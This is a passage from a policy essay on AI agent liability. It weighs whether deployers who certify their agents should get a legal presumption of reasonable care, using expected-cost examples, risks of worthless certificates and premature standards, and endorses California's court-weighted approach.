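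Supporters can make a reasonable economic case for protection. Suppose a deployer's agent has a 2% chance per year of causing $1 million of harm, and courts find deployers careless in half of such cases, so the deployer's expected liability is $10,000. Certification costs $4,000 and cuts the chance of harm to 1.5%. It prevents $5,000 of expected harm, which makes it worthwhile for society, but it saves the deployer only $2,500, so the deployer does without it. If a presumption of reasonable care means that certified firms lose only 20% of cases, the deployer's expected liability falls to

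> 1.5% × 20% × $1 million = $3,000

It now saves $7,000 and gets certified. The insurer benefits as well, because it can predict the outcome of a claim more easily.

The objection is that the deployer would also buy a worthless certificate. If certification left the chance of harm at 2%, expected liability would be $4,000, and the deployer would save $6,000. It would therefore still pay the $4,000 fee, although nobody would be safer. Without legal protection, a worthless certificate saves the deployer nothing. Legal protection therefore makes firms more eager to be certified and less interested in whether the certification works. It also shifts losses to victims, whose uncompensated harm rises from $10,000 a year to $12,000 with the useful certificate and $16,000 with the worthless one.

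Verification organizations would then compete for customers who want protection at the lowest cost. The licensing model addresses this by letting the state revoke the license of an organization whose certified products keep causing harm. But the state would first have to notice the harm, and rare or silent failures could take years to show up in any record.

Another danger is locking in a standard prematurely. If a legislature had protected firms that followed the best practice of 2023, it would have rewarded them for testing chatbots' answers. The same protection would later have covered agents that make payments, even if no one had tested what those agents do with money. Firms that had paid for certification would also have had reason to oppose a stricter standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a standard written into law too early may be easy to game or unrelated to risk.

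California's compromise seems right while so little is known about whether certification predicts losses. A court can consider what the auditor tested and how recently, and give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one. If insurers' claims data eventually show that a particular certificate is associated with fewer or smaller losses, lawmakers would have grounds for a stronger presumption, preferably one that lapses unless the evidence is renewed every year or two.
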